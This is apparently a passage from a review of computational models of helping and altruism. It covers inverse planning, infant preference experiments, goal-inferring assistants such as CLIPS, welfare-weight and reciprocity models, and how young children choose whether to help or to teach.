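| Reach the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Reach the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help Small | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder Small | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Visual cues worked slightly better for the flower and the tree, since an agent that keeps approaching a tree probably wants it. But the cue model often failed to distinguish helping from hindering, even when people were very sure which it was. When it was trained on the scenarios without a boulder, its predictions for the scenarios with one correlated at only 0.42 with people's judgements. By the end of the full videos, the most likely goal according to inverse planning matched people's judgements in 23 of the 24 scenarios.

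The comparison was somewhat unfair to the cue model. Its ten cues included Small's distance from each object but not whether Small was getting closer, an obvious sign of help. Adding that cue might have narrowed the gap between the models, though it would be less useful when Large moves a boulder before Small has made any progress. Ullman and colleagues also chose parameter ranges for their own model that suited the animations. Even so, their result is good evidence that people judge whether one agent is helping another by considering what the other wants.

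People sometimes classify an action as helping when the model doesn't. In one scenario, Small is about to enter the room with the flower when Large comes up from below, pushes Small one step forward and goes off to the tree. Participants took the push as strong evidence of helping. The model did not classify it that way, because Small was so close to its goal that Large could have saved itself the effort. Many courtesies are like this, such as holding a door for someone whose hands are free. Participants may have considered only whether the push moved Small towards its goal, and not whether it was worth the effort.

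The model also can't explain why people help with hopeless goals. Suppose a runner has no chance of finishing a marathon, and a friend's coaching would raise that chance from zero to one in a thousand. If finishing is worth 10 to the runner, the coaching adds only 0.01 to their expected reward, so the model predicts that even a devoted friend wouldn't coach them. Ullman and colleagues suggest making the helper's utility also depend on the other agent's value function, which measures how good a position is by the rewards likely to follow from it. This would explain the coaching only if the friend calculated that value from the runner's own hopes, since a realistic estimate would still be close to zero. The friend may also care about things the formula omits, such as the runner's company or respect for their effort.

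### Whether infants prefer helpers

Research with infants inspired some of these animations. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants in their first year a climber struggling to get up a hill. They reported in 2007 that the infants preferred a character that helped the climber to one that hindered it. The infants may have worked out what the climber wanted and liked the character that helped. But the helper also moved in the direction the climber had been trying to go, so the infants may just have liked the matching movements.

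*The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) used a scene that avoids this problem. Ten-month-olds saw a character repeatedly reach for one of two toys while two other characters watched. Barriers then blocked both toys. One onlooker removed the barrier in front of the toy the character had been choosing, and the other onlooker removed the other barrier. Infants preferred the onlooker that unblocked the chosen toy.

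Neither onlooker copied the character's movements, so imitation can't explain the preference. Under the maze formula, access to the chosen toy raises the character's expected reward much more than access to the other one. Hamlin and colleagues argue, with support from a Bayesian model, that infants were evaluating the mental states behind the onlookers' actions. A simpler possibility is that infants had learned to associate the character with one toy and liked whoever brought the two together.

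Later experiments suggest that infants' judgements of helpers depend on how well they understand the goal. Infants aged 8 months and toddlers aged 15 months saw a toy bear struggle to open a box, get help from two rabbits and take out the toy inside. The experimenters then moved the toy to a different box. One rabbit opened the original box and the other opened the box that now held the toy. The toddlers favoured the rabbit that gave the bear access to the toy, while the infants favoured the one that opened the original box. Infants of 8 months have trouble understanding one action as a means to another, so they may have thought the bear only wanted the box open. In that case, both groups may have evaluated the rabbits the same way but had different ideas about what the bear wanted.

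However, the largest test of whether infants prefer helpers found no sign that they do. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents as part of the ManyBabies project. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. Among those who watched a climber, 49.34% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, and 55.85% of infants chose the one that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed reliably from chance or from the other.

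This result deserves more weight than any of the earlier small studies. If about half of the 567 infants watched the climber, the 95% interval for the share choosing the helper runs from roughly 44% to 55%, which is consistent with at most a weak preference. Lucca and colleagues also registered their plans in advance and used a standard procedure in every laboratory. The earlier meta-analysis that favoured helpers could be misleading if researchers were more likely to publish positive results.

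Infants who hadn't taken in the events might still have obscured a real preference among those who had. The published paper seemed to offer some support for this, because infants who had habituated, meaning that their interest had dropped after repeated showings, chose the helper or the upward pusher more often than the rest. But according to *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025), the difference came from the condition with the inanimate object. In the corrected analysis, habituation had no reliable effect across the two conditions, and the study's conclusions did not change.

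Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference in the hill experiment is weaker than earlier estimates suggested, develops later or doesn't exist. The results remove much of the reason to expect such preferences, though they don't directly contradict the barrier experiment or Woo and colleagues' finding that 16-month-olds favour whoever helps with a harder climb. Both findings therefore need replication in large samples before modellers can treat them as established. Infants might also recognise help without preferring the helper, since reaching for a character measures liking, not understanding. The evidence that adults use inverse planning doesn't depend on how infants behave.

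### Acting on a guess about the goal

Misreading a scene may lead an onlooker to think badly of someone and a helper to do the wrong thing. In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) give the example of someone moving house who hires a helper with whom they share no language. The helper can see that things need moving, but has to work out from the other person's actions what should go where.

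Their experiment turned this into an online game for 80 pairs of players, with ten rounds per pair. The board had three rooms, each with two halves, and ten coloured blocks, some of which covered others. One player, the principal, had one of 48 possible secret goals, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C or uncovering every block of one colour. After each of the principal's moves, the helper could move a block or pass. The instructions encouraged the players to share the work as evenly as possible.

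Kumar and Steyvers counted a move as useful if it reduced the minimum number of moves still needed, and harmful if it increased that number. A useful move has a utility of 1, a harmful move −1 and any other move 0. Their baseline helper infers how likely each goal is from the principal's moves, then calculates the expected utility of each possible response:

expected utility = sum over goals of P(goal | principal's moves) × utility for that goal

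A helper can do something useful without knowing the goal. Suppose a neighbour is carrying boxes out of the house, and a helper thinks there is a 60% chance that the boxes are going into a van and a 40% chance that they are going into the garage. Carrying a box to the van is useful (+1) in the first case and harmful (−1) in the second, so its expected utility is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Holding the front door open is useful (+1) in both cases, so its expected utility is 1.

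Real helpers were more cautious than the baseline model. They passed on nearly a quarter of their turns overall, and on more than 40% of their first turns. As the game went on, they passed less and made more useful moves.

To account for this, Kumar and Steyvers proposed a careful helper, which is more likely to pass when the two likeliest goals are close in probability. If d is the difference between those probabilities, the tendency to pass is proportional to

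ln[(1 − αd) / (αd)]

where α is a parameter fitted to each player. With α = 1, this comes to 2.2 when d is 0.1, but only 0.4 when d is 0.4. The careful model reproduced helpers' first turns better than the baseline did. That is only weak evidence for this particular rule, because the careful model has an extra parameter that exists to produce passes.

The rule also does not account for actions that would help whichever goal is correct. In the neighbour's case, d is 0.2 and the tendency to pass is 1.4, even though holding the door is sure to be useful. The same thing happens in an example from the game, where the principal moves a blue block from room A to room C, which is consistent with six goals. Moving another blue block from A to the same half of C would advance at least three of them, including clearing room A. With the settings that Kumar and Steyvers use for illustration, the careful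 helper passes 97.6% of the time and the baseline helper 0.1% of the time, and neither is much like the real players.

Kumar and Steyvers suggest that helpers passed because they wanted more evidence before committing. But the principal's next move provides evidence whether or not the helper passes, so passing doesn't in itself give the helper more evidence. Passing makes sense if a wrong move seems likely to do more harm than a right one would do good, or if a wrong move might make the principal's next move harder to interpret. Kumar and Steyvers acknowledge that helpers may also have been unsure which goals were possible.

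Effort could also explain the early passes. The baseline model gives full value to progress towards the principal's goal and ignores the effort of moving a block. Suppose instead that the helper has a w of 0.5 and the effort of each move reduces utility by 0.2. When the expected benefit of carrying a box to the van is 0.2, the utility is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the helper waits. Once the helper is 95% sure that the boxes are going into the van, the expected benefit rises to 0.9 and the utility to 0.25, so they start carrying. The basic formula for helping could thus produce early passes without a special rule, though Kumar and Steyvers did not compare it with their models.

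### Showing a helper what to do

The person who needs help (the principal) can make their goal easier to guess by choosing moves that fit fewer possible goals. In an example from Kumar and Steyvers, the principal wants all the blue blocks in room C. Moving a blue block there and taking a green block off a blue one would each bring the goal one move closer, but the first move is consistent with 6 of the 48 possible goals and the second with 12. A principal who wants help should therefore move the blue block.

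Principals tended to do this. Their useful first moves fitted fewer alternative goals than useful moves picked at random (p = 0.002). Kumar and Steyvers model this with a pragmatic principal, who chooses moves according to how likely each one makes the helper to guess correctly:

P(move | goal) ∝ exp(P(goal | move) / τ)

If the helper considers all the goals that fit a move equally likely, the correct goal has a probability of 1/6 after the direct move and 1/12 after the other. At a temperature (τ) of 0.2, the pragmatic principal is about 1.5 times as likely to make the direct move as the other. A baseline principal, who considers only progress, has no preference between them. The pragmatic model also gave the first moves that principals actually made a higher rank than the baseline model did.

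However, principals may not have been trying to communicate. Putting a blue block where it belongs is also the most obvious way to start, while uncovering another block takes more planning. People might choose the same first moves when playing alone, and the experiment had no solo condition to rule this out. The clearest test would be to have principals choose between a move that makes progress and one that only reveals the goal. The pragmatic model chooses moves only by what the helper can learn from them, so it could predict too many moves that reveal the goal without advancing it. Kumar and Steyvers fitted their models only to first moves, when revealing the goal is most valuable. Later in the game, a principal has no reason to keep signalling once the helper has understood the goal.

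### Machines that infer what a person wants

People outside such games can usually say what they want, but they often leave something out. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that combines what a person says with what they do. In simplified form, it calculates

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal) × P(goal)

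Inverse planning gives the probability of the actions. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, estimates how likely the person would be to use those words.

Suppose a player in a world of locked doors walks towards a red door and says, "Can you get me the key?" The request could mean either a red key or a blue one, so an assistant that follows instructions literally has to guess. Suppose also that the two goals started out equally likely, and that the player's path is four times as probable if they want to go through the red door as if they want to go through the blue one. CLIPS would then assign an 80% probability to their needing the red key. If their next sentence is three times as probable under the red goal as under the blue one, that probability would rise to about 92%.

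Knowing the goal also lets an assistant fill gaps in an instruction. If the player asks for the red key but will have to pass through a blue door too, the assistant can bring both keys. This is useful when the assistant has understood the goal, but intrusive when the player had a reason to ask for only one.

The researchers tested CLIPS in a grid of doors and keys and in VirtualHome, a simulated household. CLIPS identified goals much more accurately and cooperated more efficiently than a program that followed instructions literally, inverse planning from one kind of evidence, or GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that accepts images and text. Newer models might close some of that gap. CLIPS's inferences also correlated strongly with human raters' judgements about what the person wanted and how to help.

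CLIPS did well both at agreeing with raters and at identifying the goal, which is important because raters can misread a person too. But to calculate probabilities over goals, an assistant needs some account of which goals are possible. That is much easier to provide for a grid of doors and keys than for a real home, where someone may take a chair into the kitchen to sit on it, to reach a shelf or to mend its leg. If the assistant does not consider the real goal, further evidence can make it more confident in a wrong one.

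## Learning whose welfare counts

People give a friend a higher w than an acquaintance. A model with a separate w for each person doesn't specify a w for someone new. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that people work out each w from a few general principles about whom to value.

### From principles to people

Their model uses a recursive utility, a utility function that contains other agents' utilities as terms. In its basic form,

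U = v_self × own reward + (1 − v_self) × sum over others of (a_j × reward of person j)

a_j = φ_j + sum of the weights v of every principle that applies to person j

The model has six principles: self, kin, in-group, everyone, direct reciprocity (people with whom one exchanges favours) and indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends). Their weights, v, add up to 1. The extra term φ_j covers feelings about a particular person that no principle explains. Dividing the utility by v_self gives the altruistic weight for person j:

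w_j = a_j × (1 − v_self) / v_self

When v_self is 0.5, w_j equals a_j. The example in the table is a person with this v_self who also puts 0.2 on kin, 0.1 on the in-group, 0.1 on direct reciprocity, 0.05 on indirect reciprocity and 0.05 on everyone.

| Other person | What applies | w |
|---|---|---|
| Sister | kin, in-group, everyone | 0.35 |
| Neighbour who trades favours | in-group, direct reciprocity, everyone | 0.25 |
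| Stranger from another group | everyone | 0.05 |
| Close friend from another group | everyone, plus φ = 0.3 | 0.35 |

In a deeper version, each person values the others' utilities and not only their rewards. If Ben's w for Ann is 0.5 and Ann's w for her daughter is 0.8, then Ben indirectly gives the daughter a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, even if he has never met her. The simulations used only the basic version.

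### Inferring someone's principles

A learner sees only what people do and has to infer the principles behind it. The simulated learners watched two kinds of decision. In one, a person could give up some of their own welfare so that someone else gained more. In the other, a person with nothing at stake chose which of two others would benefit.

In a decision of the second kind, Dana can give 12 units to her brother or 20 to a stranger, and she chooses her brother. A learner starts out thinking two sets of principles are equally likely. Both put 0.5 on self, but a family-first Dana puts 0.4 on kin and 0.1 on everyone, while an even-handed Dana puts 0.1 on kin and 0.4 on everyone. Her w for her brother is 0.5 in either case, but her w for the stranger is 0.1 if she is family-first and 0.4 if she is even-handed. The family-first Dana therefore values giving to her brother at 6 and giving to the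 stranger at 2, while the even-handed Dana values them at 6 and 8. With an inverse temperature of 1, the family-first Dana chooses her brother 98% of the time and the even-handed Dana 12% of the time. After seeing the choice, the learner should be 89% sure that Dana is family-first, and its estimate of her w for any stranger, not just the one in this decision, should fall from 0.25 to about 0.13.

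The inference is hierarchical because the learner also assumes that members of a group have similar principles. Dana's choice is therefore some evidence about her neighbours' principles too, and observing her neighbours helps the learner interpret her choice.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried this in a simulated society of 20 agents, split into two groups, in which each agent had one relative. The learner mostly saw its own kin and in-group. It quickly inferred their principles, but its estimates of the other group's principles remained very uncertain. It also had to infer which agents had reciprocal relationships. It soon identified the members of the wider cooperative community, but it was slower and less accurate about pairs that exchanged favours, because such pairs were rare.

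The results come from simulations, not tests on children, and show that a learner could solve the problem with a good deal of help. The simulated learner started with the correct six principles and knew who was related to whom. The reported estimates also rest on 500 to 2,000 observed decisions. A child who noticed ten such trade-offs a day would need seven weeks to seven months to see that many.

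In an early application of the hierarchical approach in 2018, Richard Kim and colleagues, including Kleiman-Weiner and Tenenbaum, used real answers from adults. The answers came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They are judgements about imaginary strangers, so they are weak evidence about whom the same visitors would help.

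### Adopting other people's values, and revising one's own

Knowing what other people value doesn't settle what to value oneself. In the model, learners set their own principles in two ways.

The first is external alignment, in which learners adopt the values of the people they value. They choose the weights v that minimise

sum over others of a_j × sum over principles of (own v − person j's v)²

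For fixed a_j, the solution is an average of other people's weights that gives more influence to the people the learner values more. Suppose a child values her mother at 0.8 and a neighbour at 0.2. If the mother puts a weight of 0.4 on kin and the neighbour puts 0.1, the child's weight on kin will be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. But her new principles may lead her to value more people, whose principles then also enter the average. In the simulations, learners with a very strong attachment to a caregiver copied that caregiver, while those with a weaker attachment moved towards their group's average.

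External alignment can spread a saint's values or a demagogue's, but it can't produce a value that nobody yet holds. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add internal alignment, in which learners revise their principles to fit their attachment to a particular person. They minimise

sum over others of (how much the learner values person j − how much the new principles would value person j)²

Imagine a woman who puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.4 on her in-group and 0.1 on everyone. She knows three outsiders, each with a w of 0.1, and becomes so fond of one that her w for him rises to 0.5. The best single value for all three outsiders is then the average of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, or about 0.23. So she raises her weight on everyone to 0.23 and cuts her weight on the in-group to 0.27, which keeps her in-group's total at 0.5. The other two outsiders now matter more than twice as much to her as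 before, although her feelings about them haven't changed.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate the two processes by contrasting someone who loves a saint with someone who loves a sinner. A prejudiced white admirer of Martin Luther King can copy his impartial values. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn grows fond of Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and has to rethink a morality that gives Jim little weight. Such a change isn't guaranteed. A father who despises gay people and learns that his son is gay could widen his principles, which is the only response the model allows, but he could also treat his son as an exception, love him less or live with the inconsistency.

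### Fast and slow moral change

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied change over generations by letting each generation learn from the one before. They started with a society that favoured kin and in-group members, and varied how many agents formed an attachment to someone other than their caregiver.

When agents formed these attachments at random, about half went to outsiders. If 25% of agents formed one in each generation, impartial principles predominated after three generations. At 15%, the society shifted completely, but over many generations, and at 5%, it barely changed. Change was much slower when agents instead became attached to those they met most often, who were mainly in their own group. Even at 25%, impartial principles took about ten generations to overtake parochial ones. Without internal alignment, the society hardly changed at any of these rates. This nearly follows from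 the model's design, since averaging existing values can't move a whole society in a new direction.

A saintly exemplar could shift agents' values within one generation, and the shift was larger when the exemplar influenced 75% of agents rather than 25%. The shift persisted, but it grew only when later generations also learned from the exemplar, as people do when they retell the stories of saints.

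The simulations also suggested that a society that begins with impartial principles keeps them even when its members form attachments mostly within their own group, because valuing everyone already includes valuing one's own group. But these attachments were all positive. When the experimenters gave an impartial learner a hatred for one person, the learner's principles narrowed. The results are therefore a reason to think that friendship within a group does no harm to impartial values, but they don't suggest that moral progress is permanent.

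The speeds in generations shouldn't be taken literally, since 5% of a 20-agent society is one agent. The important prediction is that the same number of new friendships should change a society's values far more if they cross group lines. Researchers could test this by tracking people's principles before and after they befriend an outsider, and checking whether they also come to value outsiders they don't know.

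### Valuing those who value you back

In the 2017 model, two agents either have a reciprocal relationship or they don't, and nothing explains how one starts. Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, addressed this with what he called recursive reciprocal utility. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, developed the idea into an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility is

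U = own reward + sum over others of (P(person j is also a Reciprocator) × reward of person j)

So w is a probability. The agent values a partner as much as itself when it is sure that the partner follows the same rule, and not at all when it is sure that the partner doesn't.

Suppose Bob, a Reciprocator, meets Alice, and each in turn can pay 1 to give the other 3. Bob starts out 50% sure that Alice is a Reciprocator, and thinks she is otherwise equally likely to be selfish or an altruist who helps everyone. He weights her gain by the probability that she is a Reciprocator, so giving has a utility of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and he would give. Now suppose Alice moves first and keeps her money. If people do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time, Bob's probability that she is a Reciprocator drops to 9%. The utility of giving falls to 0.09 × 3 − 1 = −0.73, so he keeps his money too.

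But if Bob had moved first and kept his money by mistake, a Reciprocator in Alice's place would have good reason to keep hers. When she does, the probability that she is a Reciprocator rises to 66%, and Bob gives on his next turn. To tell whether a refusal is selfish or justified, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her. The Reciprocator avoids an endless regress by using the conclusions an outsider would draw from everything that both players have seen.

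After a long history, one unexpected selfish choice lowers confidence in a person less. If Bob is already 98% sure of Alice and she unexpectedly keeps her money, he is still 83% sure of her.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in simulated evolution, in which agents tend to copy the highest-earning types. In one set of games, the costs, benefits, options and number of players varied at random, so no two decisions were alike. Against selfish and altruistic agents, the Reciprocator became the most common type when pairs played at least three rounds together. It also succeeded when agents never met twice, if enough of them could watch one another's choices.

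The other set used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the rivals included fixed rules. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, and win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if that move scored well and otherwise switches. The Reciprocator was the most common type under most conditions. Cooperation among the fixed rules broke down once agents made mistakes more than 10% of the time, while the Reciprocator still won at error rates of 20 to 30%. Agents that always defected won when games were very short or mistakes very frequent.

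The Reciprocator did less well when agents misperceived one another's actions. In one-off games that everyone watched, selfish agents took over once about 7.5% of observations were wrong. The Reciprocator assumes that everyone has seen the same thing, and misperception makes that assumption false without anyone noticing.

It also had every type in the competition on its list of possible types, an advantage that people lack, since they may meet a partner whose motives fit nothing on their list. In the random games, every gift was worth more to the receiver than it cost the giver, and with an average cost of 1, about 37% of the options cost the giver nothing. These results are good evidence that working out a partner's motives can benefit a player, but they can't show that people reciprocate this way, because none of the players were human.

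People probably differ from a Reciprocator in how they treat unconditional altruists. Once a Reciprocator is sure that a partner is an unconditional altruist, w, the weight it gives to that partner's welfare, falls to zero because the altruist follows a different rule. Most people would think it shabby to stop caring about someone because that person is kind to everybody.

### Choosing a partner from small signs

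The Reciprocator learns about partners from what they give and refuse to give. But Davis and colleagues point out that direct help often comes after a relationship has formed, too late to inform the choice of partner. Someone who helps a friend move may be kind only to friends, or may want to be seen helping. Leaving a colleague the snacks she likes is a smaller act, but people may do it when no one is watching and before they are friends with her.

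In the second of their snack experiments, participants also had to infer the preferences. They saw what two office workers had bought on their last five visits to a bakery, then which two of four snacks the morning worker took, leaving the rest for the afternoon worker. The model's correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.87 to 0.71 without the assumption that a second treat of the same kind is worth less. The experimenters picked 25 of 1,386 possible trials so that the model's predictions ranged from very selfish to very altruistic. This spread makes the test clear, but it also tends to raise correlations, and everyday choices may be harder to interpret.

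A considerate choice could also reflect fondness for one colleague (φ in the 2017 model) or a principle that covers everyone. Only the principle makes the chooser a good partner for somebody new. Davis and colleagues recognised this ambiguity and repeated their first experiment with a different cover story. They report that their model captured those judgements as well. Outside the laboratory, an observer can check whether the chooser is equally considerate towards strangers or people they have no reason to like.

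### What welfare weights leave out

All these models treat a moral decision as a matter of how much each person's welfare counts. Critics can object that people also owe one another things that don't depend on welfare, such as keeping a promise. If you have promised to help a friend on Saturday, but another friend you value equally would gain slightly more from your help, then under the basic formula you should break the promise.

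Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2017) mention a related difficulty. A parent may normally favour their own child, but should treat all the children alike when chaperoning a school trip. The parent's obligations change because of the role they agreed to take on, not because they love their child any less.

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that moral thinking is largely about finding arrangements that everyone involved would accept. To show how this differs from maximising total welfare, they consider ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would not agree to it. The Nash solution, a standard theory of bargaining, instead maximises the product of the two people's gains. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(10 − x), which is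 largest when each gets five.

No fixed w reliably produces that split. If the first person decides alone, each token they give away reduces their own payoff by 1 and is worth 2w to them, so they keep everything when w is below 0.5 and give everything away when it is above. At exactly 0.5, they don't care how the tokens are divided. Adding inequality aversion helps, but a person who wanted equal payoffs would keep about 6.7 tokens, not five. The formula yields five each if it weights both people equally and adds the logarithms of their gains, because maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising a product. A modeller can therefore reproduce the bargain with welfare weights, but only by changing how gains count. Levine and colleagues think an even split fits ordinary intuitions better than giving everything to one person. People might also split the tokens evenly just because tokens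 are what they see.

Levine and colleagues suggest that people use shortcuts because they can't negotiate every decision. People imagine what others would agree to, rely on past agreements, or follow general rules and welfare weights that usually lead to acceptable results. On this view, the welfare weight w is a useful approximation to a bargain rather than the foundation of morality.

Defenders of welfare weights can add the missing considerations to the formula. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty when an action breaks a rule. If the penalty is large enough, you keep your promise on Saturday. But a large enough benefit to someone else would still outweigh any finite penalty. That is the correct result for most promises, but it seems wrong for the right not to be tortured. A penalty also doesn't explain why your friend can release you from the promise just by saying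 so, whereas a theory based on agreement does.

Explaining concern for others through agreement also has gaps. A person with poor alternatives gets less from a bargain, so a desperate worker may accept terrible pay and still be better off than with no job. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people think this is wrong, and that their theory doesn't readily explain belief in equal rights regardless of bargaining power. They also exclude the sense of duty to one's own children from the theory, because that duty probably doesn't come from negotiation. A weight on the welfare of kin describes a parent's care for a newborn more naturally than a bargain does, because the newborn has nothing to offer and can't agree to anything.

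## When young children help, teach or leave others to learn

By 18 months, most children will help an adult they have just met. This is usually instrumental helping, which means helping someone complete an action, for example by handing back something the adult has dropped. A few years later, children can also help by teaching. Because a teacher can't cover everything, helping well then includes choosing what to leave for the other person to find out.

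### Helping a stranger at 18 months

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, gave 24 children aged 18 months the chance to help an experimenter they didn't know with ten problems. In one, he dropped a marker and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. In others, he bumped into closed cabinet doors with his hands full of magazines, or a book slipped off the stack he was building. In perhaps the hardest, he tried to get a spoon out of a box through a hole that was too small, apparently unaware of a flap in the side.

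Each problem had a control version in which similar events happened but the man didn't need help. For example, he threw the marker down on purpose, or bumped the doors while lifting the magazines on top of the cabinet. Every child saw five real problems and five controls, so each comparison was between two groups of 12 children.

In six of the ten problems, children did the helpful thing reliably more often in the real version than in the control, and 22 of the 24 children helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average, and 84% of the helping came in the first ten seconds, while the man was looking only at the object. He then began to glance at the child, and after 20 seconds he named the problem ("My marker!"). By contrast, the pedestrians in Zwirner and Raihani's card experiment were much more likely to help when someone asked, but they were on their way somewhere, while the toddlers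 in the laboratory had little else to do.

*The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a 2024 review, lists similar results from Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, although the overall rate of helping varied between cultures.

The other four problems produced no reliable difference, but this may be weak evidence about how much the children cared. With 12 children in a group, a study can easily miss a moderate difference. Bridgers and Gweon (2018), in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, add that a helper has to work out how to help as well as what the other person wants. If a toy won't play music, its owner may be pressing the wrong button or the toy may be broken, and the owner needs a demonstration only in the first case. Bridgers, Altman and Gweon (2017), in *How can I help?*, found that children between two and four fit their help to the cause of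 the failure. A younger child who stands and watches may have a high altruistic weight, w, but not know how to help.

The same doubt applies to the three young chimpanzees that Warneken and Tomasello tested with a familiar caretaker. All three fetched objects that she was reaching for (one did so ten times, compared with three times in the control version), but they didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem. An outstretched arm shows what someone wants and how to help. The chimpanzees may have been as willing to help with the cabinet as with the dropped objects, but less able to see what was wrong.

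### Concern, company or a finished job

Psychologists disagree about why toddlers help. A child may care about the man, enjoy joining in, or want to see the job finished, and all three motives lead the child to pick up the marker. In the basic formula, concern for the man is w times his reward, while the other two motives are part of the child's own reward.

Warneken (2013), in *The Development of Altruistic Behavior*, argues that toddlers help out of altruism. They help when their parents are out of the room, so they aren't just obeying. They leave an enjoyable toy to help and make their way past obstacles, which is hard when they have only recently learned to walk. Offering them a toy as a reward doesn't make them help more, and those who have received material rewards help less once the rewards stop.

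These findings are good evidence that children don't help merely out of obedience or because they are bribed. They are much less useful for distinguishing concern from the other two motives, because a child who helps for fun also needs no reward and may also lose interest after being paid.

The control conditions also can't show whether children want to help the man or only want jobs finished. They show that children don't simply like handing over markers. But when the man throws the marker down on purpose, he has no unfinished job, so a child who only wants jobs finished would leave it there too. Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, suggest that toddlers think of other people's goals in the same format as their own. On this view, a toddler opens the cabinet because the magazines need to go in, which is a reason for anyone in the room to open it. This motive is neither selfish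 nor quite an altruistic weight, since the child hasn't assigned the reward to anyone in particular.

Some evidence that young children help because they want to join in comes from *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, which reports that preschoolers preferred to help people who needed it but infants did not. In some of its tasks, one person lacked an item and another already had several. Infants tended, if anything, to help the person who had several. They may have wanted to take part, or they may have responded to any sign that someone wanted something. However, they could also have cared about both people without realising that another item is worth less to someone who has plenty, so the result may reflect what infants understand as much as what motivates them.

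The motives lead to different predictions when somebody else picks up the marker first. A child who cares about the man, or who wants the job done, should be content, but a child who wanted to join in should not be, having missed the chance. Telling the first two motives apart would require the man to change his mind about wanting the marker while it was still on the floor.

### Which toy to teach

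A lesson usually covers only part of what someone could learn, unlike handing over a marker, which solves the whole problem. In *Children consider others' expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach*, Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon (2016) asked how children choose which part to teach. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019.

Stanford News' *Young children have intuitions of great teachers, Stanford researchers find* describes an experiment in which children aged five to seven explored two toys on their own. The experimenter then told them that a friend would need help learning to play with the toys later, and asked which one they wanted to teach. The researchers already knew that children found a glowing orb that changed colour more interesting than a toy that played music. They made toys harder to work out by adding buttons and requiring combinations of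 them. Across six conditions, the toys differed in how interesting they were, how hard they were, or both.

The model applies the naive utility calculus to the learner. A lesson gives the learner the reward of one toy without the cost of working it out, and the learner explores the other toy alone. In its simplest form,

learner's utility = reward of taught toy + (reward of other toy − cost of discovering it)

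If toy A is worth 10 and takes 6 units of effort to discover, and toy B is worth 8 and takes 1, the teacher should teach toy A.

| Toy taught | From the lesson | From exploring the other toy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 17 |
| B | 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 12 |

The difference of 5 is the difference between the two costs. The rewards cancel out because the learner ends up enjoying both toys either way. The children favoured the harder toy, but they also favoured the more interesting one, which this simple sum gives a teacher no reason to do.

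How fun a toy is affects whether to teach it once the learner might not discover it alone. Suppose two toys each take 3 units of effort to work out, and one is worth 10 and the other 6. If the learner is certain to succeed, teaching either toy yields 10 + 6 − 3 = 13. If the learner makes the effort but has only an even chance of success, teaching the better toy yields 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 3 = 10, and teaching the other yields 6 + 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 8. A learner may also decide not to explore. A sensible learner would not put in 6 units of effort to discover a toy worth 4, so a lesson on it gains the learner 4, not 6. If learners explore only when it is worthwhile, and then always succeed, the benefit of a lesson is the toy's reward or the effort needed to discover it, whichever is smaller.

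Simpler rules can't explain the children's choices. A teacher who considered only fun would have no preference between two equally fun toys, and one who considered only difficulty would have none between two equally hard toys. The children also didn't just teach their own favourite. When one toy was dull and hard to work and the other was fun and easy, they tended to teach the dull one but chose to play with the fun one themselves, which is the best evidence that they were thinking about what the learner would gain.

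Pride could still explain part of the preference for harder toys, since a child can be prouder of mastering a hard toy than an easy one. Asaba and Gweon (2018), in *Look, I can do it!*, report that young children give up opportunities to teach to show how competent they are. But pride in mastery wouldn't explain a preference for the more interesting of two equally hard toys.

Another possible rule is to pass on whatever adults have taught you. LuCiD's *Let me teach you what I know* describes a study in which two-year-olds saw an adult discover an easy action by accident and were deliberately taught a harder one. They then chose which action to teach someone else. Because the taught action was also the harder one, a preference for it would fit either this rule or one that favors harder actions. The children in the toy study explored both toys by themselves, so they had no lesson to pass on.

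### The price of a lesson

The model counts only the learner's effort, but teaching also takes effort. For a teacher with w = 0.3, the 5 extra units that the learner gains from a lesson on toy A rather than toy B are worth 1.5 units. If teaching toy A takes 2 units more effort, the teacher will choose toy B, even though they know that toy A would help the learner more.

Gweon, Chu and Schulz (2014), in *To give a fish or to teach how to fish?*, varied what the learner needed and made part of the lesson take more effort. Their 48 participants, aged four to six, played with two blocks that switched on a red or a green light when placed on either of two mats. The block alone determined the colour. One mat was beside the child, and the other was about six feet away, where the child could reach it only by going round a table or climbing on it.

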